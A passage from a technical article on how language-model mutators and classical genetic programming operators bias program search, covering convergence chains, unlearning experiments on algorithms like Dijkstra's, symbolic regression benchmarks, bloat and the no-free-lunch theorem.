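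#### How much the instruction matters

Gurkan and colleagues picked four of the 50 instructions and ran 30 chains with each, all from the medium program:

| Instruction | Mean unique programs | Mean unique skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
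| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |

With the first instruction, the model matched subtree mutation. The averages have narrow confidence bands, but individual chains can differ a good deal. The one earlier chain with the same instruction and starting program visited 86 skeletons.

Some of these differences arise because the model followed its instructions. Swapping one action for another is a small mutation that leaves the skeleton unchanged. A random operator restricted to such swaps would never leave its first skeleton either, whereas subtree mutation can replace most of a program in one step. The contrast between 143 skeletons and 7 therefore depends partly on the choice of classical operator.

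The chains returned to the same whole programs more often than small steps alone would explain. The example program above allows 11 single swaps, so an operator that chose among them at random would undo its previous change only once in 11 steps, and less often in a longer program. With five of the instructions that asked for slight or minor changes, chains from the small program visited exactly 4 programs in 300 steps. This looks like a preference for certain changes.

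The effect of a particular wording is hard to guess. From the small program, an instruction to introduce "a change to the existing structure" led to 28 programs, and one asking for "structural changes" led to 124. The bias therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, so users who retarget the mutator by describing a new goal in the prompt may unintentionally change how widely it explores.

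#### Differences between models

Gurkan and colleagues also ran the four instructions on seven models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. Claude Sonnet 4 visited as few as 6 programs and one skeleton. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning visited up to 301 programs, with no repeats, and up to 225 skeletons. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite both explored more with reasoning than without.

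A language-model mutator doesn't have to converge, although most of the seven models converged under most or all of the instructions. The comparison between models is the weakest part of the evidence, because each combination of model and instruction had only one chain. Failed attempts and the backup models may also have added variety. GPT-5 Mini without reasoning needed up to 15 retries per step, and its backup was the larger GPT-5.1. Most of the models were small, and none is among the strongest of 2026.

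It is also unclear how far the results extend beyond this one language. Models have seen far more Python than grid-agent code, which could make their habits in Python either stronger or more varied. Gurkan and colleagues didn't run the programs, so they don't know how much the programs' behavior varied. Replacing TURN_LEFT with MOVE_FORWARD keeps the skeleton but can completely change where the agent goes. The chains converged, but nobody rated the programs for readability, so the ones they converged on may be no more readable than the earlier ones.

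### What a chain can reveal about preferences

A mutator that keeps returning to a few programs may favor them. In that case, chains from different starting programs should arrive at the same ones. But the mutator may instead be making small changes and undoing them, which would keep each chain near its own starting program. Gurkan and colleagues counted forms within each chain and didn't compare where chains from different starting programs ended, so their counts fit both explanations.

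Psychologists use a method called *iterated learning* to infer preferences from chains of estimates. A participant sees some data ω and estimates an unknown quantity θ. The experimenter then generates new data as if that estimate were true, shows them to the next participant or the same one again, and repeats this many times. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) explains that if all participants draw their answers from the same posterior, p(θ | ω) ∝ p(ω | θ) p(θ), the estimates eventually follow their prior, p(θ).

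The prior is stable. If the current estimate θ is drawn from p(θ), then θ and the data ω generated from it have the joint distribution p(ω | θ) p(θ). The next estimate is drawn from p(θ | ω), which is also the distribution of the current estimate given those data, so the next estimate also follows p(θ). *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) applied the method to language models, and researchers have used it to infer the models' priors about proportions, causal strength and everyday quantities.

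The assumption that participants draw their answers at random from the posterior matters. Suppose a participant considers every bias of a coin equally likely, but always reports the share of heads in the ten tosses they see. The experimenter then makes the next ten tosses with a coin that has the reported bias. Eventually all ten tosses will match, and the estimate will stay at 0 or 1. The chain would suggest a strong preference for extreme values, although the participant has none. If the participant instead drew answers at random from the posterior, the chain would cover the whole range evenly.

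A mutation chain differs from iterated learning because the model rewrites a program it receives instead of estimating something from data. The chain may still settle into a stable distribution, the P₀ of the free-fitness formula, but the theorem doesn't imply that this distribution matches the probability that the model would write each program from scratch. The model's default in single proposals could well be a different program from the chain's attractor.

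Comparing different starting points avoids some of these assumptions. Gurkan and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind by Perez and colleagues (2024), who had language models rewrite texts in sequence, as in the game of telephone. Properties such as positivity and difficulty moved toward equilibrium values. To estimate these values, Perez and colleagues fitted a line to the relation between the first and last value in each chain. If the line is

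last = a + b × first,

the value that stays unchanged is a / (1 − b). With b near 0, the chain forgets its starting point and the attraction is strong. With b near 1, the chain ends about where it began relative to the others, and there is little evidence of an attractor. The same test would work for any measurable feature of a program, such as its length or its number of comments.

### Repeated refactoring for readability

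In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) took 230 Java files from a well-kept educational collection and made two altered versions of each, one with meaningless names and comments and one with no comments. GPT-5.1 then refactored every version five times, each time receiving only the latest code and the instruction "Refactor this code for improved readability." No evaluator chose among the results. The prompt did state a goal, so these chains of refactorings show how the model changes code when asked to improve readability, which may differ from how it would change code without that request.

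Most of the change came early. For the original files, 45% of lines were unchanged in the first round, 76% in the second and 92% in the fifth. The model split code into smaller functions, so the average file grew from about three methods to about six, and from fewer than 60 lines of code to about 73. It also changed names and deleted comments, although the files already followed good practice.

Peitek and colleagues conclude that the three versions converged on a shared form, but their similarity score supports this only weakly. The similarity between the originals and the versions without comments fell from 0.98 to about 0.87. The similarity between the versions with meaningless names and each of the others rose only from 0.85 to about 0.87. The score covers only lines that differ between two versions, so it could miss some real convergence. But pairs that all end up at about 0.87 haven't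 necessarily moved toward one program.

Inline comments give clearer evidence. Files that began with an average of 1.3 and files that began with none both ended with about 0.2. In the fitted line, b is therefore close to 0 and the attractor is about 0.2 inline comments per file. The starting point still mattered for the total number of comment lines, which differed among the three versions at the end. The final numbers of methods and lines of code also agreed, but this is weaker evidence because all three versions started with the same code structure.

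Peitek and colleagues also tried two more specific instructions. When the prompt emphasized naming, the model kept renaming things. In files without comments, renaming affected about 30% of lines on average, compared with 8% under the general instruction, and some names alternated between versions. The model does not seem to settle on one set of names when asked to improve them. When the prompt emphasized comments, the model kept or added more of them and mostly made few changes after the first round. As in the grid language, the result depended on what the prompt asked for.

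### Readable, conventional and familiar code

People often describe the code a language model prefers as readable, conventional or familiar. Readable code is easy for people to understand, conventional code is what programmers usually write for the job, and familiar code resembles code that was common in the model's training data. These properties often occur together, but the evidence for each is different.

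The evidence that language-model mutators prefer readable code is weak. When asked to improve readability, GPT-5.1 moved toward shorter functions and fewer comments, but no programmers rated the results. Peitek and colleagues point out that the deleted comments may have recorded design decisions or explained past fixes, and that the model's changes may reflect a standard of quality that differs from human conventions. The model also made these changes on request, so they are poor evidence of what a mutator does when prompted only for a new version.

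The evidence that models favor conventional choices is better, at least for libraries. In Twist and colleagues' web-server project, 88% of answers used Flask, which dates from 2010, and 9% used the newer FastAPI. Both are normal choices, and the models favored the older one. For the trading platform, programmers would normally choose a compiled language, but the models mostly wrote Python. Their preference followed overall popularity more closely than the convention for the task.

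Familiarity could explain that pattern, but this is hard to test because developers seldom disclose their training data. Python first had the most contributors on GitHub in 2024, and Twist and colleagues doubt that the mix of languages there is enough to explain the preference for it. They suspect that developers include extra Python in the training data or encourage it in post-training, where typicality bias could also contribute. The model's training data probably contained few of the exact programs in the grid language, but the model's chains still converged. If familiarity is the cause there, it must work through general patterns, such as common ways of nesting conditions. Gurkan and colleagues didn't measure the probability the model assigned to the programs it kept returning to.

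## Do language models fall back on algorithms they already know?

A language model can produce a working program by recall, by recombination or by an unfamiliar method. *Recall* means writing out an algorithm from the training data, such as best fit for bin packing. *Recombination* means putting known parts together in a new way, as FunSearch's variations on best fit seem to do. An *unfamiliar method* has a central idea that the training data didn't contain. The borders between these categories are vague because any program can be broken down into familiar operations.

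A high score doesn't reveal which of these happened, since the evaluator only runs the program. Suppose a model recalls the right algorithm with probability r, and otherwise works out a solution with probability s. If recall always leads to a pass, then

score = r + (1 − r) · s

One model could score 90% on the benchmark with r = 0.9 and s = 0, and another with r = 0 and s = 0.9. But on an equally hard task with no published solution, the first would always fail. Even a good estimate of s wouldn't separate recombination from unfamiliar methods, because s includes both.

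### Making a model forget one algorithm

To estimate s, an experimenter has to prevent recall. Training a new model without the algorithm would do this, but it would be prohibitively expensive. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) instead used *unlearning*, which is further training that stops a model from revealing chosen knowledge. They picked 20 foundational algorithms, including Dijkstra's for shortest paths and Euclid's for greatest common divisors. For each one, they made Gemma-4-12B and two versions of Qwen3-4B (Thinking and Instruct) forget it.

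The unlearning had two stages. Zhao and colleagues first trained the model on about 3,000 examples that taught it to react to the algorithm's name as if it were meaningless. They made these examples by replacing the name with a random string, recording the original model's confused answers, and putting the real name back. They then used reinforcement learning on 40 to 60 questions about the algorithm. A second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gave a reward of 1 to answers that were readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm, and 0 to all others. Including ordinary math and coding examples in the training helped preserve the model's other abilities. On separate test questions, the three models revealed no knowledge of the target algorithm in 90 to 96% of answers on average.

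Zhao and colleagues then gave each model a programming problem that called for the missing algorithm, with a time limit strict enough to rule out the usual slower methods. The model could run code and had up to 20 rounds. After a failed submission, a *verifier*, by default another copy of the unlearned model, explained what was wrong without giving the solution. The problem came with no hint, a high-level hint that gave the general idea, or a step-by-step hint that described the whole procedure. For Strassen's method of multiplying matrices, the high-level hint is to split each matrix into quadrants and use fewer than eight multiplications, while the step-by-step hint lists the seven products to compute.

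Each model had 128 trials per algorithm and hint level. The average success rates over the 20 algorithms were:

| Model | Original, no hint | Unlearned, no hint | Unlearned, high-level hint | Unlearned, step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7% | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 38.0% | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 80.3% | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

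For 9 of the 20 algorithms, none of the three unlearned models ever recovered the algorithm without a hint. The clearest case is Boyer and Moore's majority vote, which finds the element that fills more than half of a list. It keeps one candidate and a counter, raises the counter when the next element matches the candidate, and lowers it otherwise. When the counter is at zero, the next element becomes the candidate. The program takes about eight lines. Before unlearning, Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved this problem in 96% of trials. Afterwards it solved it in no trials without a hint and in all trials with the step-by-step hint. It could still write the code but didn't come up with the idea on its own, so in a program search the failure would be in its proposals.

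The transcripts include a failed run in which Qwen3-4B-Thinking, having forgotten Dijkstra's algorithm, submitted Bellman–Ford, a slower shortest-path algorithm that it still knew. The program timed out, and the verifier correctly identified running time as the problem. In round 20, the model submitted Bellman–Ford again and suggested that the time requirement might be a mistake. In another run, the same model tried Bellman–Ford in round 3 and found a version of Dijkstra's algorithm in round 4.

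The verifier's feedback made success more frequent but didn't increase the number of algorithms recovered. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average success rate was 20.5% without a verifier, 30.1% with its own copy as verifier and 36.6% with the stronger DeepSeek model, but it recovered 10 of 20 algorithms in all three settings. Zhao and colleagues suggest that success depends heavily on the direction a trial takes at the start, in which case new trials would help more than further revision. Program search can run many trials. A method with a 2.3% chance of success per trial would fail all 128 trials about 5% of the time, but a search with thousands of samples would probably find it.

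### Too little or too much forgetting

Unlearning may leave some recall in place, or it may damage other abilities. Let r′ be the recall that remains and k the fraction of the ability to work out a solution that survives. The measured success rate is then

r′ + (1 − r′) · k · s

Incomplete unlearning makes r′ positive, so the models look more inventive than they are. This may have happened with Dijkstra's algorithm, which the models still showed knowledge of in 18 to 28% of test answers. Gemma-4-12B recovered the algorithm in 88% of trials, and some of those recoveries could be recall. But leftover recall can only raise the success rate, so it can't explain why nine algorithms had no successes. For those, either s or k must be close to zero.

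Zhao and colleagues treat the measured rate as an approximate upper bound on the models' ability to invent. That holds only if k is close to 1, and for some algorithms it probably wasn't. On AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, Gemma-4-12B fell from 82% to 46% after forgetting the inverse Burrows–Wheeler transform and to 53% after forgetting the Hungarian algorithm. The step-by-step hints are a second check. These are Gemma-4-12B's success rates for the nine algorithms that no unlearned model recovered without a hint:

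| Algorithm and purpose | Original, no hint | Original, step-by-step hint | Unlearned, step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strassen (multiply matrices) | 60.9% | 62.5% | 88.3% |
| Majority vote (find a majority element) | 95.3% | 85.9% | 87.5% |
| Knuth–Morris–Pratt (find a pattern in text) | 89.1% | 93.8% | 85.9% |
| Pollard's rho (factor an integer) | 88.3% | 90.6% | 68.8% |
| Inverse Burrows–Wheeler (undo a reordering of text) | 21.1% | 57.8% | 48.4% |
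| Hungarian (assign jobs at least cost) | 82.0% | 78.9% | 17.2% |
| Manacher (find the longest palindrome) | 94.5% | 93.8% | 15.6% |
| Hierholzer (use every edge of a network once) | 53.9% | 71.1% | 13.3% |
| Stoer–Wagner (split a network at least cost) | 93.0% | 93.0% | 6.2% |

For Strassen, majority vote and Knuth–Morris–Pratt, the hint restored the unlearned model's performance, so a lack of coding ability doesn't explain its failures without the hint. For the Hungarian, Manacher, Hierholzer and Stoer–Wagner algorithms, the model mostly failed even when given the procedure, so we can learn little about its proposals from those failures. The averages over all 20 algorithms, 73% for the unlearned model and 84% for the original with the same hints, don't show this difference between algorithms.

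A successful hint also shows only that the model can turn a description into code. The unlearning may have made the model avoid the idea itself. The instructions for Dijkstra's algorithm required the judge to withhold the reward from any answer that stated the core mechanism, even as a fresh derivation, and to penalize the suggestion that a priority queue could solve shortest-path problems. The failed Bellman–Ford run included the idea of processing nodes in order of distance with a priority queue, but the model rejected it as belonging to a different algorithm. Zhao and colleagues kept the test problems out of the unlearning data, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it. They also ran the unlearning only once for each model and algorithm.

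### Blocking the names

Zhao and colleagues also tried a milder intervention that doesn't change the model's weights. While the model generated text, they set the probability of certain tokens to zero so that it couldn't write the names of algorithms. They tested four reasoning models without hints, including two larger ones, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. The success rate fell by 18 to 31 percentage points, with an average of 23, which is a relative decline of 19 to 39%.

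The two larger models lost the least, 19% and 21%, compared with 28% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 39% for Gemma-4-12B. This fits the idea that stronger models depend less on names, although four models are too few to establish a trend.

The method blocks more than the target's name. Zhao and colleagues built each list of blocked tokens by taking the first token of every name in the model's own answers, including misspellings and names of other algorithms. For Dijkstra's algorithm on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the list has 42 tokens, among them the starts of "Bellman" and "Prim" and the single letters D, F and K. The models' AIME scores fell by an average of 6 points and their scores on an unrelated coding benchmark by 4, so general disruption probably accounts for part of the drop. Oddly, Gemma-4-31B still solved every trial for the Hungarian algorithm but only 28% for Dijkstra's, which is usually considered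 much easier.

Still, much of the effect seems to come from losing a cue for recall. With names available, Qwen3-4B-Thinking identified one problem as a case for the Stoer–Wagner algorithm and solved it. When names were blocked, it proposed a simple calculation on single nodes that doesn't answer the question, and its success rate on this algorithm fell from 70% to zero. The knowledge was presumably still in the weights, but the model no longer retrieved it. For Dijkstra's algorithm, however, it described the same steps in other words and usually succeeded.

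### Known equations in unusual forms

*Symbolic regression* is the search for a formula that fits a set of data. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built *LLM-SRBench*, a symbolic regression benchmark designed to make recall less useful. They took 100 physics equations from the Feynman lectures and solved each for one of its input variables. The formula for relativistic mass, m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²), would become v = c · √(1 − m₀²/m²). The physics is the same, but textbooks print this form less often. This part has 111 problems. Another 128 combine standard scientific terms with invented ones, such as an unusual saturation term added to a chemical reaction rate.

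The best method, LLM-SR, got the right form of the equation for 31.5% of the rewritten problems. LLM-SR is an evolutionary program search in which a language model (here GPT-4o-mini) writes the candidates. Models given the problem description but no data reached at most 7.2%. On the problems with invented terms, the best scores ranged from about 10% in physics to 28% in materials science.

Averaged over all methods and models, performance was much worse on the rewritten equations than on the original Feynman equations, even when the formulas were equally long. Shojaee and colleagues take this as a sign that models had memorized the standard forms. But the comparison is biased toward that conclusion, because they removed rewritten problems that a model could solve without data and did not filter the original set in the same way. Running a classical method with no knowledge of physics on both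 sets would show whether the rewritten forms are also harder to fit.

Later papers disagree about how well rewriting prevents recall. *A-SR* (2026) warns that a rewritten equation can keep recognizable algebraic patterns, and *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (2026) leaves these problems out for a similar reason. Newer scores are also hard to compare. *InsightSR* (Ling, Cun and Chen, 2026) reports 80.2% on the rewritten problems, up from 50.5% for the previous best method. But this score measures numerical accuracy (predictions within 10% of the true values), and a formula can predict well without having the right form. The language model in *InsightSR* also suggests building blocks to a genetic programming engine rather than writing the final formulas itself.

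The correct form of a formula is still hard to find. On the problems with invented terms, *Learning to Design SR Solvers* reports a success rate of at most 12.7%. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026), which used GPT-5 to judge whether two formulas match, reports single-digit scores for the methods it compared.

A formula can be new as a whole even though all its parts are familiar. Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*, tested this on the problems with invented terms. They ran the same search with two lists of candidate terms. One was a fixed library of powers, exponentials, logarithms, sines and similar terms, assembled without information about the problem. The other came from a language model that saw the variable names and scientific context.

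| Candidate terms | Predictions within 1% | Right form |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed library | 77.7% | 19.8% |
| Language model | 49.8% | 8.1% |
| Both | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Polynomials only | 27.5% | 1.6% |
| Polynomials and language model | 58.1% | 10.1% |

Adding the model's terms to the full library made little difference. By the 1% standard, the library also solved 254 of the 257 cases that the model's terms solved. The model helped a lot when the library contained only polynomials, because it supplied the missing exponentials and sines. Most of these problems therefore test recombination, and a good score on them isn't evidence that the model used an unfamiliar method. Yao and colleagues limit this conclusion to their libraries and search budget, and don't claim that language models are useless for symbolic regression.

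### Open problems and the strongest models

The unlearning experiments used models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, and LLM-SRBench's original scores come from old models. The strongest models may be better at working without recall. Outsiders can't apply unlearning to a model whose weights are private, but they can test it on problems that nobody has solved.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of this kind. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) explains that Bloom chose 68 conjectures for their interest and difficulty from 652 open problems associated with Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and may spend $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets raised GPT-6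 Astra's total to 5. By October 29, 17 of the problems had solutions, many of them from a large release of proofs by OpenAI, according to the benchmark's results page (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026).

GPT-6 Astra's results can't be explained by recall of finished solutions, because nobody knew a proof or disproof of any of these conjectures in August 2026, and the evaluated models' training data ended by June. In the formula, r is zero, so s must be above zero for at least some hard problems. This is strong evidence against the view that language models can only repeat known solutions.

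The methods may still have been familiar. The models could consult 476,000 mathematics papers during the attempts, and a new proof may apply a known technique where nobody had thought to use it. An earlier AI solution to an Erdős problem about distances between points in the plane relied on a deep theorem that mathematicians already knew. Epoch AI notes that mathematicians still have to study the five new solutions to determine what kind of ideas they contain. In a separate case, an AI system proved a 2019 conjecture that the two mathematicians who posed it had tried and failed to prove. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that one of them may do further work inspired by the AI's ideas. This suggests the proof contained something useful to an expert, which could be a new combination of known methods or a new method.

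The failures are also weak evidence of a bias toward familiar ideas. Human mathematicians haven't solved those problems either, and some of the difficulty comes from writing proofs in Lean. The proof about distances took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A model might also have an unfamiliar idea but reach its spending limit before formalizing it.

Open problems are also unusual because they have no known solution for a model to reproduce. In an ordinary program search, a familiar algorithm will often produce a valid program with a decent score. A model that can find new proofs when it has to may still fall back on familiar algorithms when they are good enough, and the Erdős results don't measure that tendency.

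### When a known algorithm is the right answer

Preferring known algorithms may be good inference. People have tested the standard algorithms for decades, and a programmer who needs shortest paths should normally use Dijkstra's algorithm. Zhao and colleagues asked for a "brand-new approach" but set time limits meant to admit only the known algorithm or an equivalent, so a model that ignored the request and recalled the textbook method gave an answer that would pass.

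Models can do better by recalling an algorithm than by following careful instructions. The original Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved the Hungarian algorithm's problem in 44.5% of trials without hints, but in only 1.6% with the step-by-step hint. Zhao and colleagues think that such hints led models to implement the description piece by piece, with more chances for error, instead of recalling a complete algorithm. Scientific context helped in Yao and colleagues' experiment too, where hiding the variable names and the subject lowered the language model's score from 49.8% to 41.1%.

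This reply is convincing for a model that has been given the goal and responds to evidence. A good prior should lose influence as failures accumulate, so the model that resubmitted Bellman–Ford after repeated timeouts wasn't making a good inference. One run of a small model that had been through unlearning can't show how common this is. The reply has a more general problem in program search, where a user may change the evaluator but not the prompt. The model then gets information about the new goal only from the parent programs that survive selection. Early parents may contain almost no information about the change, and in that case the model's tendency to propose a known algorithm can't be an inference about the new goal.

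## Is classical genetic programming any more neutral?

A random operator has no training data from which to reproduce Dijkstra's algorithm or any other textbook method. This makes it a natural baseline. Gurkan and colleagues used subtree mutation as theirs, and its chains visited about 143 skeletons each. But an operator can produce a lot of variety and still favor some programs heavily. Classical systems have several such biases, starting with the language in which they write programs.

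### Functions, variables and grammars

Before a run, the user lists the functions, variables and constants that programs may contain. If the list has only the four arithmetic operators, x and a few constants, the search can approximate eˣ but cannot express it exactly. *Search Bias, Language Bias, and Genetic Programming* (Whigham, 1996) calls the limits on which programs are possible *language bias*, and the way a system creates new programs *search bias*. Language bias determines which candidates have a proposal probability of zero, and search bias determines how the probability is spread over the others.

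Two systems can have the same language bias and different search biases. Many systems build programs from a *grammar*, a set of rules that lists the alternatives for each part of a program. *Initialisation and Grammar Design in Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Computation* (Dick and Whigham, 2022) gives two grammars that allow exactly the same formulas. In the first, an expression is an operator with two arguments, a function with one argument (such as sine), a constant or a variable. The second lists every operator and function separately and puts constants and variables together in one category.

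Suppose a formula can use nine input variables, and a generator picks among the alternatives in each rule with equal probability. Under the first grammar, half of the leaves are constants, and the average formula has four nodes. Under the second, a tenth of the leaves are constants, and the average size is infinite unless the user sets a depth limit. Nobody would choose between these grammars based on how many constants they think a good formula contains.

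The effect on the final result depends on the search method. Dick and Whigham found that random search seemed to reach good solutions faster with the first grammar on two of four regression problems. Genetic programming on grammar trees was less sensitive to the choice of grammar, but it performed poorly on another problem with two grammars that needed deeper trees than its depth limit easily allowed. Grammar designers can duplicate rules to even out the probabilities, but this can be cumbersome. For one benchmark, a series of these corrections expanded the grammar from 22 rules to 3,300.

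The bias can also change during a run. In *Grammatically-based Genetic Programming*, Whigham (1995) modified the grammar as evolution proceeded and called the result a learned bias. In a related experiment on a small Boolean problem, Whigham gave the grammar rules their own fitness values. Every legal program remained legal, but some became more likely, and the results improved. The evaluator can therefore influence how a classical mutator's proposal distribution changes.

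### The first population

The search also needs programs to start from. A common method, called *grow*, picks each node at random from all the functions and variables, and ends a branch whenever it picks a variable. The *full* method picks only functions until it reaches the depth limit, so every branch has the same length. Many systems create half the population with each method, using a range of depth limits.

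The grow method produces smaller programs when the problem has more variables. Suppose there are four two-argument operators and a depth limit of six. With two input variables, each node above the limit is an operator with probability 4/6, and the average program has about 19 nodes. With 16 variables, the probability falls to 4/20, so 80% of the programs are a single variable and the average size is 1.7 nodes. A user who moves the search to a dataset with more columns would therefore get smaller starting programs without changing the generator.

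Selection may compensate for a poor initial population. On one of Dick and Whigham's regression problems, the method of creating the first programs clearly affected random search but hardly affected grammar-based genetic programming. However, subtree mutation often uses the grow method to create replacement subtrees, so the same bias can enter the population throughout a run.

### Subtree crossover and program size

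*Subtree crossover* replaces a randomly chosen subtree of one parent with a randomly chosen subtree of the other. Suppose both parents are the bin-packing rule S − R, which has three nodes, and crossover picks each node with equal probability. The child has one node with probability 2/9, three nodes with probability 5/9 and five nodes with probability 2/9. The mean size is still three, because crossover removes as many nodes as it inserts on average, but the sizes have begun to spread.

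Poli, Langdon and Dignum (2006), in *On the Limiting Distribution of Program Sizes in Tree-based Genetic Programming*, worked out where this leads when all programs have the same score. If every operator takes two arguments, the probability that a tree has n operators, and therefore 2n + 1 nodes, approaches

P(n) = (1 − 2p) · C(2n + 1, n) · (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹ · pⁿ

Here C(2n + 1, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n + 1, and the average program size determines the constant p. In one simulation, Poli and colleagues started with 100,000 trees of exactly 31 nodes and applied only crossover for 500 generations. The average size drifted slightly, to 27.3 nodes, which corresponds to p = 0.397. For this value, the formula predicts that 12% of the programs have a single node and 29% have at most five, while a few very large trees keep the average up. The simulated sizes matched the formula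 closely.

This makes crossover produce the same short programs very often. In the same example, Poli and colleagues calculate that it produces a given one-node program once every 16 crossovers and a given three-node program once every 89. For a given 21-node program, the rate they give is less than one in 77 million. That is still too high for a specific tree, because their count of programs omits the 16,796 possible shapes of a binary tree this size. Including them lowers the rate to about one in 1.3 trillion.

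Poli and colleagues could prove that the distribution is stable only when every function takes one argument. For other trees, they relied on simulations and numerical checks. They also didn't mix functions with different numbers of arguments. *An Overview of Schema Theory* (2014) reports that, for programs without branches, crossover can push lengths toward a characteristic distribution strongly enough to overpower selection. It suggests starting with a population that already has that distribution.

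### Bloat

In runs with an evaluator, average program size often grows instead, without a matching gain in score. This is called *bloat*. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) describes runs in which trees kept growing, even after every program in the population had the same score, until they reached a limit of a million nodes. But if a population came to consist only of small trees, crossover couldn't enlarge them again.

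Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024), in *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, review several explanations. According to one, useless code protects a program from harmful changes. Consider the rule

(S − R) + (R − R) × T

where T is any subtree with 21 nodes. Since R − R is zero, the rule packs exactly as S − R does. It has 29 nodes in total, so subtree mutation picks a node in T, where a change has no effect, 72% of the time. The children of this rule keep their parent's score more often than the children of S − R do, and selection can therefore spread the longer rule although it packs no better.

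Another explanation is that long versions of a program outnumber short ones. Once a search stops finding improvements, it moves among programs with equal scores, most of which are long. A further explanation is that crossover produces a surplus of small programs, which are usually too simple to score well. Selection removes them, so the average size rises. Useless code may also sit mainly in small subtrees near the leaves. When crossover replaces one of these with a subtree of ordinary size, the child would be larger but keep its parent's score.

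These mechanisms can operate together, and researchers haven't settled on one explanation, but all of them require selection. Banzhaf and Bakurov cite a finding that bloat disappears when the search ignores fitness, and that otherwise growth is proportional to the selection pressure. Bloat would therefore not appear in a neutral chain. It still nearly meets the definition of an implicit objective, because no evaluator rewards the extra length and the growth occurs under many different evaluators.

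The severity of bloat depends on the operators. *Bounding Bloat in Genetic Programming* (2018) proves that a simple mutation-only algorithm, on two artificial problems, produces trees that exceed the necessary size by at most modest logarithmic factors. It also points out that making deletions more likely than insertions would favor shorter programs. Users commonly handle bloat in the evaluator instead, by subtracting a small penalty for each node.

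Bloat mostly changes a program's text rather than its behavior. When Banzhaf and Bakurov removed the ineffective code from trees evolved on five datasets, the remaining trees were much smaller but behaved the same.

### Many programs, few behaviors

Even an operator that chose all programs with equal probability would favor some behaviors, because more programs produce them. Hu, Ochoa and Banzhaf (2022), in *Phenotype Search Trajectory Networks for Linear Genetic Programming*, measured this in a system small enough to analyze. Each program has six instructions, and each instruction applies a logical operator to two registers and stores the result in one of two writable registers. There are 64 trillion programs but only 256 possible Boolean functions of the three inputs.

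Hu and colleagues drew a billion programs at random. If every function had an equal share, each would appear about 3.9 million times. These are some of the actual counts:

| Function | Programs in a billion |
|---|---|
| Always false | 109 million |
| The opposite of one input | 46 million |
| One input XOR (the other two joined by AND) | 772 |

The constant function is so common partly because the output register starts as false. Each instruction writes to that register with probability 1/2, so 1 in 64 programs never write to it. These are about 16 million of the billion programs, four times an equal share. Other programs write to the register but still always produce false.

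Hu and colleagues found that functions requiring more instructions were computed by fewer programs and were harder for evolution to discover. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026) reports similar simplicity biases in biology. Allowing longer programs wouldn't necessarily remove the imbalance. Banzhaf and Bakurov cite earlier work showing that, beyond a certain length, the distribution of scores among random programs stops changing.

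Whether an operator is neutral therefore depends on whether one counts programs or functions. If it produces every program with equal probability, it will produce the constant false function about 140,000 times as often as XOR. To produce every function with equal probability, it would have to make some programs far more likely than others.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem says

If every search has biases, one might hope that some biases are at least better than others for all purposes. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, rule this out in one precise sense. Take a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores, and consider every way of assigning scores to candidates. For any two search algorithms a₁ and a₂,

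Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where the sums run over all evaluators f, and d is a sequence of scores from m different candidates. Averaged over all evaluators, every algorithm has the same chance of seeing any given sequence of scores.

With three programs that can each score 0 or 1, for example, there are eight possible evaluators. A search that tests the first two programs finds a score of 1 under six of them, and fails only when both programs score 0. A search that tests the third program and then picks one of the other two by any rule also succeeds under six. The first score doesn't help predict the others, because every combination of the remaining scores is equally common.

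The biased mutator's higher average is consistent with the theorem because the average covers only two evaluators. This mutator found design A reliably and design B rarely, and it outperformed the even-handed mutator across those two. But its extra probability for A has to come from other designs, so it does worse under evaluators that reward those designs.

The theorem doesn't imply that algorithms perform equally well on the evaluators people use. Most of the evaluators it averages over assign scores with no pattern. Many would give different scores to S − R and S − R × R, even though these programs pack every item identically. Suppose these are the first two of the three programs, and the evaluator scores only the packing. Their scores must then be equal, which leaves four possible evaluators. Testing both programs finds a score of 1 under two of the four, while testing one of them and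 the third program finds it under three. In this restricted setting, a search that avoids duplicate behavior is better on average.

Wolpert and Macready say that no practitioner faces all problems with equal probability, but they add that structure in real problems doesn't by itself justify a particular algorithm. The algorithm has to match that structure, and their geometric version of the result measures how well it does. A language model trained on human code probably matches the structure of many human programming problems, which would be a legitimate advantage. Whether it matches a particular new goal has to be tested.

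The no-free-lunch theorems also count only distinct candidates. If repeats use up evaluations, a mutator that keeps proposing the same few programs does worse even on average over all evaluators. The theorems therefore do not imply that the repetition in the model's neutral chains helps on other evaluators.

### How the two kinds of bias differ

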